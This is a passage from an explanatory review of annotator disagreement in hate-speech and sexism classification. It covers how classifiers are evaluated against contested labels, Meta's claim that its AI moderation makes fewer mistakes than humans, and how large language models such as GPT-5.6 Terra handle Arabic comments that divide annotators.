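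The experiment did not test soft-label training fairly either, because it measured only the top label, whereas soft-label training is meant to predict how votes divide. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) found that soft labels improved the match with annotators' votes on contested Arabic comments but worsened it on unanimous ones. Muhumuza and colleagues are right that no training method can reliably guess a label that depends on which three people voted, but their results don't show whether a classifier can learn how opinion divides.

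### What data each method needs

| Method | Votes | Information about annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Several per post | None |
| Per-annotator heads | Preferably hundreds or thousands per annotator | A code linking each person's labels |
| Jury learning | At least 20 per annotator in the original study, and enough annotators in each group | The same code, plus any characteristics used to choose jurors |

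Soft labels are the easiest to adopt because they need only the vote counts for each post. Per-annotator heads and jury learning need each annotator's labels, but most datasets with several annotators per post give only the majority label or the percentages, according to *Dealing with Disagreements*. HateXplain identifies its annotators by code but has no demographic information, which is one reason Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't test jury learning. Per-annotator heads are also a poor fit for typical crowdsourcing, in which many people each label a few posts. Hiring fewer annotators for longer would help, although a small pool represents fewer points of view.

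Modelling individuals also creates a privacy risk. A person's judgements about race, religion and sexuality can reveal a lot about their politics, and a per-annotator model can predict their opinion of posts they have never seen. Replacing names with codes is necessary but may not be enough. Gordon and colleagues' test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men, and adding an age and an education level could narrow that group to one person.

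*Dealing with Disagreements* recommends releasing individual labels only in anonymised form and with appropriate consent. For these methods, annotators should know that researchers will use their labels to imitate their judgement as well as to train a general classifier. Researchers can also record annotators' characteristics in broad categories and set a minimum size for any group a user can select. A stricter safeguard is to show users only a jury's total vote. That would remove the part of Gordon and colleagues' design that lets users open a juror's profile, read all of that person's labels and see how much members of the same group differ.

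## Measuring a classifier's accuracy when annotators disagree

Annotator disagreement limits the score a classifier can get on a test set, because no classifier can match every vote when annotators disagree. This limit is usually higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other, and it depends on how researchers turn votes into test labels. Some researchers nevertheless conclude that a classifier can't do better than the agreement rate. *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling* (Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2022) argues that annotator agreement puts an intrinsic limit on what a classifier can achieve.

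### Why the agreement rate is not a ceiling

Suppose everyone would give the same label to 60% of the posts in a test set. Each of the other 40% divides opinion, with 70% of people choosing one label and 30% the other. Two randomly chosen annotators agree on all the clear posts and on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the divided ones:

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.832

The best possible classifier gives every post its more popular label. If a single annotator labelled the test set, this classifier would be right on all the clear posts and 70% of the divided ones, or 88% overall. If the test labels came from a majority vote of three annotators, the vote would match the more popular label on 78.4% of the divided posts, and the classifier's accuracy would rise to 91.4%.

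| Test labels come from | Best possible classifier | A new annotator |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 88.0% | 83.2% |
| Majority of three | 91.4% | 84.5% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 88.0% |

The classifier scores higher than the new annotator in every row, even though it is no better at interpreting any of the posts, because it has learned which opinion is more common. The annotator gives a personal opinion, which is sometimes in the minority. A classifier that outscores people on a test like this may therefore be no better than they are at identifying hate speech.

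The agreement rate doesn't determine the ceiling either. Two annotators would also agree 83.2% of the time if about a third of the posts divided people evenly and the rest were clear, and the best classifier would then match one annotator's labels only 83.2% of the time. If instead every post had a popular label that 90.7% of people chose, agreement would be the same but the best classifier would score 90.7%. For yes-or-no labels and an agreement rate A, the ceiling against one annotator's labels lies between

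A and [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2

The agreement rate is the limit only in the first of these cases. Researchers need more than two votes per post to find out how close their data are to that case.

### Scoring against one annotator at a time

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend comparing a classifier with each annotator separately and averaging the scores. They reason that if a classifier flags a post that 60% of people would call a violation, 60% of people will agree with the decision. On many such posts, the classifier would score 60% against single annotators, 65% against majorities of three and 68% against majorities of five, and its score would approach 100% as the panel grew. Majority voting thus exaggerates how many people agree with the classifier. Using several annotators still helps, because averaging over them makes the estimate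 depend less on who took part.

Resnick and colleagues prove that majority labels can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose two classifiers differ on only 90 of 1,000 test posts. Classifier A mislabels 30 posts that everyone would label the same way. Classifier B gets those right but chooses the less popular label on 60 posts that divide people 70 to 30. When scored against individual annotators, A loses 30 points and B loses 24, because B agrees with 30% of people instead of 70% on each of its 60 posts. When scored against the majority label of three annotators, A still loses 30 but B loses about 34, so A ranks higher. Most platforms would presumably prefer B, because it makes no mistakes that everyone would notice.

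Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring classifiers against individual annotators unless each item has an objectively correct label and a mistake does the same harm whether the item is obvious or difficult. Tumour detection meets both conditions, because a biopsy can supply the correct label and a missed tumour harms the patient equally whether it was easy or hard to spot. If both conditions hold but nobody can supply the correct labels, no panel size is guaranteed to rank classifiers correctly.

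Resnick and colleagues think this last situation is uncommon. It may be more common in content moderation, since a platform could reasonably hold that its policy settles every case and that each wrongful removal matters equally. Such a platform would do best to have people who know the policy well label a sample of posts, with enough time and context to judge each one properly.

A classifier's score can be misleading even when the labels are quite accurate, if the classifier shares the annotators' mistakes. In an example from the same paper, 90% of the human labels are correct. A classifier that is always right scores 90% against them, but so does one that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats all the human mistakes and makes as many of its own. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when the same annotators label the training and test posts.

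To put a score in context, Resnick and colleagues propose "rater equivalence", the smallest number of people whose combined judgement does better than the classifier. In the example with 60% clear posts, the majority vote of three annotators matches another annotator's label 84.5% of the time, and the majority vote of five matches it 85.4% of the time. No panel of any size would beat the best classifier's 88%. A platform whose alternative is one moderator per post can use this measure to see whether a classifier would be an improvement. The panel's votes have to be combined well, because a poor method lowers the panel's score and makes the classifier look better by comparison.

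### Annotators compared with themselves, each other and a classifier

Some studies use the same measures for people and classifiers. Evkoski, Pelicon and colleagues (2021), in *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech*, had ten trained annotators label 60,000 Slovenian tweets as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. Every tweet received two labels, from different annotators for 90% of tweets and from the same annotator for the other 10%. Kralj Novak and colleagues used these tweets together with English and Italian YouTube comments. The table gives alpha, calculated with the labels as an ordered scale, and the share of matching labels in brackets. The classifiers were BERT models, tested on posts they hadn't seen in training.

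| | Same annotator twice | Two annotators | Classifier and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian tweets | 0.79 (88%) | 0.60 (79%) | 0.57 (80%) |
| English comments | Not measured | 0.60 (78%) | 0.60 (83%) |
| Italian comments | Not measured | 0.59 (78%) | 0.58 (84%) |

The classifiers agreed with annotators about as well as annotators agreed with each other, as measured by alpha. The English and Italian classifiers matched annotators' labels 5 to 6 percentage points more often than annotators matched each other's. Some of that advantage probably arises because the classifiers were tested on a random sample of posts, which contained more harmless material than the training posts. The training posts were chosen to include more hate speech. The annotator figures for Slovenian cover both sets, and those for the other languages probably do too. The English classifier matched only 75% of labels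 in cross-validation on the training posts.

It is also somewhat unclear what the percentages for classifiers measure. Kralj Novak and colleagues describe them as agreement with "at least one annotator", which would be easier to achieve than agreement with a particular annotator, but their formula appears to count every label.

The reported agreement rates don't establish that the classifiers have little room to improve overall, although both teams conclude this. When Kralj Novak and colleagues merged the Slovenian labels into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", two annotators agreed on 81% of tweets, and the classifier agreed with the annotators at the same rate. If annotators agree with each other on 81% of tweets, the highest rate at which any classifier could agree with them may be anywhere from 81% to 89%. The classifier could therefore be at its limit or as much as 8 points below it, and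 two labels per tweet are too few to determine the difference.

The classifiers were clearly worse than people at identifying violent posts. The F1 between two annotators was 0.62 for Slovenian, 0.55 for English and 0.62 for Italian, while the classifiers scored 0.26, 0.30 and 0.39. Kralj Novak and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of violent examples in training. The problem was not visible in the accuracy scores. Almost no posts were violent, so classifiers matched 99% of the labels for whether a post was violent.

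The Slovenian annotators also contradicted themselves on 12% of the tweets they saw twice. Some of the disagreement between annotators must therefore come from individual inconsistency rather than differences of opinion.

### Disagreement deconvolution

Scoring against raw individual labels penalises a classifier for annotators' slips as well as for their opinions. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to take out the slips. (The same Gordon later led the work on jury learning.) They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would choose most often if they could label the same post many times without remembering their earlier answers. For yes-or-no labels, the method has four steps:

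1. Estimate f, the probability that an annotator gives a label other than their primary one. If two labels by the same person differ with probability r, then r = 2f(1 − f), so f = [1 − √(1 − 2r)] / 2.
2. Correct each post's votes. If a share s of annotators said "toxic", the estimated share with "toxic" as their primary label is (s − f) / (1 − 2f). A negative result counts as zero.
3. Draw at least ten labels for each post at random, in the corrected proportions.
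4. Compare the classifier's prediction with every one of these labels, using any ordinary score.

Few datasets have enough repeated labels to estimate how often each person's label for a post differs from their stable opinion, so Gordon and colleagues estimate this rate, f, for groups of posts with similar levels of agreement. In one group of comments, two labels from the same annotator on the same comment differed 29.1% of the time, which makes f about 0.18. If six of ten annotators called a comment in this group toxic, correcting for f raises the estimated share who consider it toxic from 60% to about 65%. A classifier that flags the comment counts as right for that 65% and wrong for the other 35%.

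The same formula can roughly estimate how much of the Slovenian disagreement was stable. With the labels merged into two, annotators contradicted themselves on 10% of tweets, so f is about 5%. Two different annotators disagreed on 19%. If slips were equally likely on every tweet, two annotators who always gave their primary labels would still disagree on about 11%. The true figure is higher if people are less consistent on tweets that annotators disagree about, which seems likely. It is lower if annotators remembered and repeated their first answers, since that would hide some slips.

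Gordon and colleagues' best-known results concern toxicity in the Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million online comments. They tested a type of neural network that was popular in a 2019 competition, and a hypothetical "oracle" that always predicts the majority label. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic example a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so guessing gives 0.5.

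| Classifier | Compared with | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Neural network | Estimated primary labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Oracle | Majority labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Oracle | Estimated primary labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Oracle | Raw individual labels | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |

The oracle's recall was 0.494, so about half of all the stable "toxic" judgements were about comments that most annotators considered acceptable. A platform that followed the majority perfectly would leave those comments up.

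These results are for an old classifier, but the oracle's scores come from the labels and wouldn't change with a newer model. The oracle's accuracy is the highest any classifier could achieve, but its recall and ROC AUC are not, although Gordon and colleagues describe them that way. A classifier that flagged every comment would have a recall of 1. The oracle's ROC AUC is 0.734, and it gives the same score to a comment that nobody finds toxic and one that 40% of people find toxic. A classifier that ranked the second above the first would have a higher ROC AUC.

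The comparison with other tasks is more convincing. On primary labels, an oracle's accuracy was 99.7% for identifying a word's sense in a sentence, 91.1% for recognising objects in pictures, 79.5% for rating adult content and 62.6% for judging the credibility of articles. The majority label therefore represented individual opinions well on the first task but poorly on the last.

The correction is only approximate. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that some annotators had labeled at least three times, so each person's most frequent answer was known. The correction brought the oracle's accuracy 27% closer to the value calculated from those answers, and its ROC AUC 36% closer, so most of the gap remained. Where a dataset has no repeated labels, the method estimates f from how well a statistical model predicts each person's votes. On the Jigsaw data, this alternative raised the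 oracle's ROC AUC from 0.734 to 0.806, so the result depends substantially on how f is estimated.

The formula in step 2 could also erase a real minority view. If f is 0.12 for a group of posts, the formula reduces the share of a view held by 10% of annotators to zero, even if those annotators all belong to the group under attack and would give the same answer every time. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that some people who waver over a post may be content with either decision, but the method still counts one of the two as wrong.

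*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), which studies how people perceive different kinds of mistakes, describes disagreement deconvolution alongside rater equivalence because both compare a classifier with individuals. *NUTMEG*, a related method, relies on annotators' backgrounds instead of repeated labels, which assumes that stable disagreement follows those backgrounds. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates how well any classifier could predict emotion labels after allowing for annotators' errors. It calculates this ceiling under several assumptions and reports that a classifier has reached a given share of the ceiling only if that is true under the most cautious assumptions. Otherwise it reports a range, which would have suited the toxicity results too.

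### Scoring predicted probabilities

Accuracy uses only a classifier's top label. To test whether a classifier predicts how annotators' labels will split, researchers use soft metrics, which compare its probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label. Suppose three of five annotators call a post hateful, so the share p is 0.6, and the classifier gives "hateful" a probability of q. A soft metric compares q with p.

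**Cross-entropy** is the same formula that researchers use as a loss in training. **Manhattan distance** adds up the differences between the predicted and actual share for each label, which for two labels comes to 2 × |p − q|. **Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares p and q with their average, m:

JS = H(m) − [H(p) + H(q)] / 2

Here H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly split. The divergence ranges from 0 when the two shares are identical to 1 when one share is 0 and the other is 1. Lower values are better on all three metrics.

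| Prediction (q) | Top label matches majority | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | No | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | Yes | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 1.00 | Yes | Infinite | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Even on this one post, the ranking of predictions depends on the metric. A prediction of 0.80 beats 0.40 by accuracy, but the two tie by Manhattan distance. The 0.40 prediction is slightly better by cross-entropy and, before rounding, by Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.029 against 0.035). A contest that ranks classifiers by accuracy may therefore have a different winner from one that uses a soft metric on the same posts.

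Cross-entropy is infinite if a classifier gives zero probability to a label that someone chose, so a few overconfident predictions can dominate the average. Its lowest possible value also depends on the votes (0.67 for this post but 0 for a unanimous one), which makes averages from two datasets hard to compare unless researchers use the KL divergence.

Manhattan distance is easy to understand, but with few votes it can favour overconfident predictions. Suppose 80% of people would call a post hateful and three of them vote. A classifier that correctly predicts 0.80 will be off by 0.41 on average, while one that predicts 1.00 will be off by only 0.40, because a 3–0 vote is the most likely result. Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same fault. If only one person votes on this post, a prediction of about 0.94 scores best on average. Jensen–Shannon divergence is never infinite, but its values have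 no everyday meaning, so few people could say whether 0.03 is good.

None of the three soft metrics accounts for the order of the labels. If every annotator considers a post acceptable, a classifier that gives "violent" a probability of 0.4 gets the same score as one that gives "offensive" 0.4. Kralj Novak and colleagues criticize mutual information, another soft metric, for the same reason and prefer the version of alpha for ordered labels.

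Gordon and colleagues' more basic objection is that soft metrics don't measure how many people would accept a platform's decisions. The platform must either remove a post or leave it up. A classifier that predicts a 60–40 split exactly gets the best possible soft score, but at least 40% of people will disagree with whatever the platform does. Soft metrics are still the right choice for a classifier whose probabilities moderators will see.

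### Removing contested posts from the test set

Some researchers test only on posts that annotators agreed about, because they consider the other labels unreliable. This raises the score without improving the classifier. In the example with 60% clear posts, three annotators would split on about a quarter of the test set. Dropping those posts would raise the best possible classifier's score from 91.4% to 98.6% and a new annotator's from 84.5% to 93.5%. About a fifth of the remaining posts would still be ones that divide opinion.

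Limiting a test set to items on which annotators agree can remove most of the hate speech. Gordon and colleagues cite a set of about 24,000 tweets in which a majority of annotators labeled 5% as hate speech, but all annotators did so for only 1.3%. A test set of unanimous tweets would leave out roughly three quarters of the hateful ones. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), the source of the Kumar data, annotators disagreed in some way about 85% of comments. That figure covers several questions, including whether people were comfortable seeing the comment, so a filter based on one question would remove fewer comments.

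Filtering out disputed posts may also favour the wrong classifier. The Turkish classifier trained only on unanimous tweets did well on unanimous test tweets but much worse on the wider set. Testing on clear cases is useful for finding inexcusable mistakes, if researchers say that the test covers only clear cases and also report results on the other posts.

### A minimal report

A single score can't show where a classifier fails, but three breakdowns would cover most of what a reader needs.

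The first is by level of agreement, showing how many test posts were unanimous, how many split narrowly, and how the classifier did on each kind. A gap like the one on HateXplain, where accuracy was over 20 points lower on contested posts, means little without a human score to compare it with. Researchers have to calculate that score carefully, because counting an annotator's own vote in the majority inflates it. In the example above, an annotator matches the majority of three other annotators 84.5% of the time, but matches the majority 91.6% of the time when they are one of the three. Using the second figure would make people look as good as the best possible classifier.

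Scoring a classifier separately against each annotator group's labels shows which group's judgements it matches best. Resnick and colleagues cite work in which algorithms that did well against labels from one crowdsourcing site did worse against labels from other people. For hate speech, the obvious comparison is between members of the targeted group and everyone else. Researchers should report the number of annotators in each group, since a difference based on a handful of people may be due to chance.

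Researchers should also report missed hate speech and false alarms separately. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful. One classifier finds ten of them and raises no false alarms, while another finds 45 but wrongly flags 35 harmless posts. Each makes 40 errors, so both are 96% accurate, even though the first would leave most of the hateful posts online and the second would penalize people who broke no rule. If the labels form a scale, researchers should report both kinds of error for each label, as Kralj Novak and colleagues did when they found the problem with violent posts.

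### Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes

In November 2026, Meta told *The Guardian* that its newer AI moderation systems make on average "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta was responding to employees who had said that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly remove posts. It attributed the figures to its "latest tests", but *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) had already reported both as results of internal tests, citing the *Financial Times*.

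Meta did not say in the statement who decided what counted as a mistake, but its other publications suggest that its own reviewers did. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before using the system. In *Precision* (2025), it says that it estimates the share of enforcement actions that were correct by having people label a sample of the affected posts again, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties. A mistake is therefore probably a decision that differs from the one Meta's chosen reviewers would have made under its policy.

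That is a sensible standard for enforcing a policy, and experienced reviewers may apply it more accurately than ordinary ones, but contested posts can still distort the comparison. Suppose Meta's posts were like those in the earlier example, and Meta compared both the AI and an ordinary reviewer with a majority of three experts. A reviewer who never mislabelled a clear post would still be counted as wrong on 15.5% of posts. An AI that always chose the more popular label on divided posts could mislabel 8% of the clear ones and still make 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewer by this measure. Meta's posts may be quite different, but nobody outside the company can rule out a similar effect without results by level of agreement.

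It is also unclear which errors Meta counts as "mistakes", but since it lists violations found separately, the term probably means wrongful removals and other penalties. If so, improvement on both figures suggests that the systems have become better at matching Meta's labels, because simply flagging more posts would find more violations but also cause more wrongful removals.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge because Meta gave no error rates. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one in twelve was wrong by Meta's own labels. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives an earlier result, that less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter was removed by mistake. Both can be true because the second figure divides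 the mistakes by everything people posted, rather than by the number of enforcement actions. Neither figure includes violations that Meta missed.

An average over all of Meta's rules is also weak evidence about hate speech. When Meta (2026) announced the new systems in March, its examples concerned scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation. For solicitation, it reported over 60% fewer mistakes. If a fifth of human reviewers' mistakes were in areas that improved that much, mistakes everywhere else would need to fall by only about 1% for the overall drop to be 13%. The average could be correct even if the systems were no better than people at judging hate speech, or were worse in some languages, so the employees' complaints are compatible with Meta's figures.

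Changes in labelling can also alter such figures. Meta reported that the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and attributed the increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. It also said it would start using AI tools to measure prevalence. If Meta used similar models to label the posts that test its moderation systems, any mistake made by both the labelling model and the moderation system would count as a correct decision.

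In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who co-chair the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight. For hate speech, the most useful results would be separate rates of wrongful removals and missed violations in each language, along with how many reviewers labeled each post and how often they disagreed. Outside annotators, including people from the targeted groups, could then label a sample of the same posts without seeing Meta's decisions.

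## How large language models judge contested posts

The classifiers described so far learned what counts as hate speech from labelled posts. With a large language model, researchers can instead put a definition in the model's instructions, or prompt, optionally with a few labelled examples. A platform that changes its policy can then edit the prompt rather than commission a new dataset.

The model's answers depend on its earlier training as well as the definition it is given. That training shaped how it responds to insults, slurs and religious language, and it influences the many cases that a short definition doesn't settle. The answers are still evaluated against human labels, so contested labels are as much of a problem as before.

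### Three annotators for each of three Arabic dialects

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared prompted models with trained classifiers in November 2026, using 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. The task was to identify sexism against women, which overlaps with hate speech but also includes stereotypes and condescending praise. Three native speakers of each dialect, two men and one woman, labelled every comment in that dialect.

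These annotators were careful, averaging 98.3% accuracy on 450 check items with a clear answer and giving the same label to 93.4% of the comments they saw twice. They still split on 34.1% of the comments, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.53. If the only cause were annotators labeling the same comment differently on a second viewing, panels of three would split on only about 10% of comments. Different thresholds for calling a comment sexist probably explain some of the rest, since one Moroccan annotator applied that label to 33% of comments and another to 55%.

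The trained classifiers were MARBERT and AraBERT, BERT-like encoders pretrained on Arabic. The main prompted model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which received the annotators' definition and, in the main test, eight labelled examples per dialect. Across the test sets, the encoders and GPT-5.6 Terra were wrong on 30–45% of contested comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones. The error rate on contested comments is less bad than it looks, because one of the three annotators is outvoted on each of these comments, so the average annotator is also "wrong" about a third of the time.

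### Similar scores from opposite errors

On the combined test set of 1,347 comments, GPT-5.6 Terra had a slightly higher macro-F1 than the encoders. The error counts below are estimates based on the published scores and how often each model predicted "sexist".

| | Macro-F1 | Comments wrongly flagged | Sexist comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.808 | 198 | 60 |
| AraBERT | 0.785 | 126 | 155 |
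| MARBERT | 0.768 | 135 | 169 |

GPT-5.6 Terra missed far fewer sexist comments than AraBERT but wrongly flagged many more comments that were not sexist. This difference barely shows in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes. A false alarm lowers precision for "sexist" and recall for "not sexist", while a missed comment lowers recall for "sexist" and precision for "not sexist", so AraBERT's extra misses largely offset GPT-5.6 Terra's extra false alarms when the models' averages are compared.

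Bazaid and Zubiaga read the comments behind these errors. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged 89 comments that both encoders classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious advice or rules about modesty, such as "the hijab is an obligation for us as Muslim women, not a choice", and 22 were neutral debates about gender roles, money or law. The encoders missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught. Many contained a generalisation within a longer story or an approving statement about women's duties. In one, a pharmacist remarked that "spinsters and divorced women" take most psychiatric medication. All three annotators labelled this comment sexist, although it contains no obvious insult.

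In some of its false alarms, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with an outvoted annotator. When only one annotator had called a comment sexist, the model also called it sexist in 51–59% of cases. Two of the three annotators on every panel were men, so siding with a woman they had outvoted counted as an error. Such agreement can't explain all the false alarms, because all three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 comments about religion or modesty "not sexist".

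The encoders also had an advantage on these comments because they had learned from other labels by the same nine people, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra had to infer those people's thresholds from a definition and a few examples. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra matched the two stricter annotators 83–85% of the time and the most lenient one 73% of the time. AraBERT matched each of the three 75–76% of the time. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that, in five datasets of offensive language, models agreed more with annotators who were more sensitive to offence. Text difficulty and annotators' sensitivity and agreement explained more of the variation than demographics did.

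Four smaller models built for Arabic did worse than the encoders and flagged 27–52% of the comments that no annotator considered sexist. All the language models did worst on Egyptian comments. Neither the mix of comments nor how far they departed from standard Arabic explained most of this gap. Each dialect had its own annotators, so the Egyptian annotators may have used a different threshold for calling a comment sexist.

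### What a definition in the prompt changes

Bazaid and Zubiaga also gave GPT-5.6 Terra a gender-neutral definition of sexism to see how much the definition mattered. The table shows the average number of false alarms over three runs.

| | Gender-neutral definition | Annotators' definition |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 270 | 235 |
| Eight examples per dialect | 238 | 206 |

The annotators' definition reduced false alarms by about 13% and hardly changed how many sexist comments the model found. It mostly stopped the model from flagging criticism of men, which was outside the annotators' definition. Examples reduced false alarms by a similar amount, but even with both, the model flagged 25% more comments than the majority did.

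The model could have followed its instructions and still raised the remaining false alarms, because its prompt contained only a one-sentence definition. The annotators' guidelines described eight types of sexism and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, all with examples. Since people also needed more than a short definition to agree, the fairest next test would be to give the model the full guidelines.

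### Looking for the posts that divide people

A language model would be more useful to moderators if it could predict which posts people would disagree about. Researchers can test this with AUROC, the same measure as the ROC AUC used earlier for toxicity. Here, AUROC is the probability that a random contested comment gets a higher disagreement score than a random unanimous one, and guessing gives 0.5. Bazaid and Zubiaga used ŝ(1 − ŝ) as the disagreement score, where ŝ is the predicted share of "sexist" votes. This score is highest when a model predicts an even split.

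No model reliably identified the contested comments. The best score was 0.672, from an AraBERT model with a separate output for each annotator. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.536–0.620 when asked to predict the vote count or imitate each annotator, and a baseline that used only word frequencies scored 0.586–0.600.

A perfect score was not possible with three votes per comment, because some divisive comments get unanimous votes by luck. Under one hypothetical distribution of opinion, panels of three would split on about 37% of comments, close to the 34% in this study. A program given the exact share of people who would call each comment sexist would then have an AUROC of about 0.82. The best model, at 0.672, is therefore closer to the practical limit than a comparison with a perfect score of 1 would imply, but it could still improve.

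Training on soft labels didn't solve the problem, because it mainly made the predictions less extreme. This moves predictions closer to the annotators' votes when annotators disagree and further away when they agree, even if the model can't tell which comments are contested. For MARBERT on the combined data, soft labels reduced the Manhattan distance from the votes by 0.26 on contested comments and increased it by 0.10 on unanimous ones. Unanimous comments are more than twice as common, so the two effects almost cancelled out. Most of the other comparisons showed a similar pattern, though MARBERT showed the opposite on Egyptian comments.

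Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had more success with English comments from Kennedy and colleagues' corpus. They prompted one model, GPT-5.4-Nano, to judge each comment from five perspectives, such as preventing harm, protecting free expression and applying the law. For each perspective, the model decided whether to keep or remove the comment and wrote a justification. Their method combines how much the decisions differ with how similar the justifications are. It is most likely to send a comment to a human when the justifications are similar but the decisions differ.

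The method achieved an AUROC of 0.72 in identifying the quarter of comments on which people disagreed most. Asking one version of the model ten times and checking how often it changed its answer gave only 0.64. The method's advantage over a simpler comparison of justifications depended on the five different perspectives, and it disappeared when all five prompts were identical. Counting the decisions alone gave 0.66, partly because the perspectives split 3–2 on 762 of the 1,000 comments.

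This result partly conflicts with the Arabic one, but the tests differ. Wawer and Chudziak looked for the widest spread in annotators' ratings, while Bazaid and Zubiaga counted any comment with one dissenting vote. Wawer and Chudziak also used human labels for 200 other comments to set their method's cut-off. Their results still suggest that prompting for different points of view finds more disagreement than repeating one question. It is unclear whether this would work as well on Arabic comments.

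### Giving the same answer twice

A model is consistent if it gives a post the same label each time. Consistency does not measure whether people would choose that label or agree with each other.

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, tested 12 models from before 2025 on Leonardelli and colleagues' dataset of tweets, each of which had five annotator votes. The table shows the models' accuracy against the majority label.

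| | Unanimous | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six proprietary models, average | 88.3% | 71.9% | 57.4% |
| Six open models, average | 86.1% | 69.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, the most accurate overall | 94.0% | 80.7% | 59.9% |

On the 3–2 tweets, the models were not much more accurate than chance, but their answers were very stable. When Lu and colleagues varied the setting that controls randomness, answers to these tweets still agreed with a kappa above 0.75. The models also tended to label doubtful tweets offensive, and their accuracy was only about 46% where annotators had voted 3–2 for "not offensive".

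Lu and colleagues call this overconfidence. It would be a mistake to treat stable answers as a sign that people agree, but stability isn't itself a fault. If 60% of people would call a tweet offensive, always answering "offensive" matches more people than switching between answers. The low accuracy is also partly due to the labels, because a second human panel would probably reverse many of the 3–2 votes.

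Asking a large language model what share of people would choose a label usually gives a more accurate estimate than inferring that share from the model's repeated answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking directly came closer to the human vote shares in more than 90% of comparisons, but repeated answers predicted the majority label better.

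A model's judgments can be consistent for reasons unrelated to what the posts say. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) tested how often models and people chose the same post from a pair, and found that the order of the posts influenced some models. A model that always chose the first post would be perfectly consistent as long as the order stayed the same. Models matched people's choices on 84–97% of pairs when the slurs differed most in offensiveness, but on only 49–60% when both posts contained the same slur.

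### Whether longer reasoning helps

Some language models write out their reasoning at length before answering. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct answers in areas where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. The reasoning could help a model consider several readings of a post, but the training could also encourage it to look for one correct answer where people disagree.

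Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary chat models built from the same base models. On items that strongly divided annotators, the reasoning models predicted vote shares better than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped. Asking the chat models to reason briefly before answering improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons on the same items.

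The results for hate speech alone are less clear. The table gives the average error in predicting the share of "hateful" votes on Gab posts when the prompt contains no examples. The last row gives the error for a small encoder that Ni and colleagues trained on human vote shares.

| | Random posts | Posts with strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, no reasoning | 0.229 | 0.233 |
| Ordinary models, brief reasoning | 0.203 | 0.207 |
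| Reasoning models | 0.177 | 0.222 |
| Trained encoder (DeBERTa) | 0.115 | 0.256 |

The reasoning models did best of the three prompted approaches on random posts and came second on the divisive ones. The trained encoder did best on random posts and worst on divisive ones. A model that confidently predicts near-unanimous votes will do well on a random sample, where people mostly agree, and badly on posts selected because people disagree about them.

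A model can also get a low error in the second column by hedging. Ni and colleagues selected posts on which at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, so a program that always predicted 50% would be off by at most 0.167, which is lower than every error in the table. The comparison isn't fair, because the models had no information about how the posts were selected, but it shows that a low error on contested posts doesn't prove that a model can recognise them.

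Ni and colleagues also read a sample of answers. In 85% of these cases, the reasoning models' answers focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the ordinary models' answers took more account of people's different backgrounds. The reasoning models' approach predicts disagreement poorly, but it might suit a platform that wants a model to apply a written policy.

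### Different models, different thresholds
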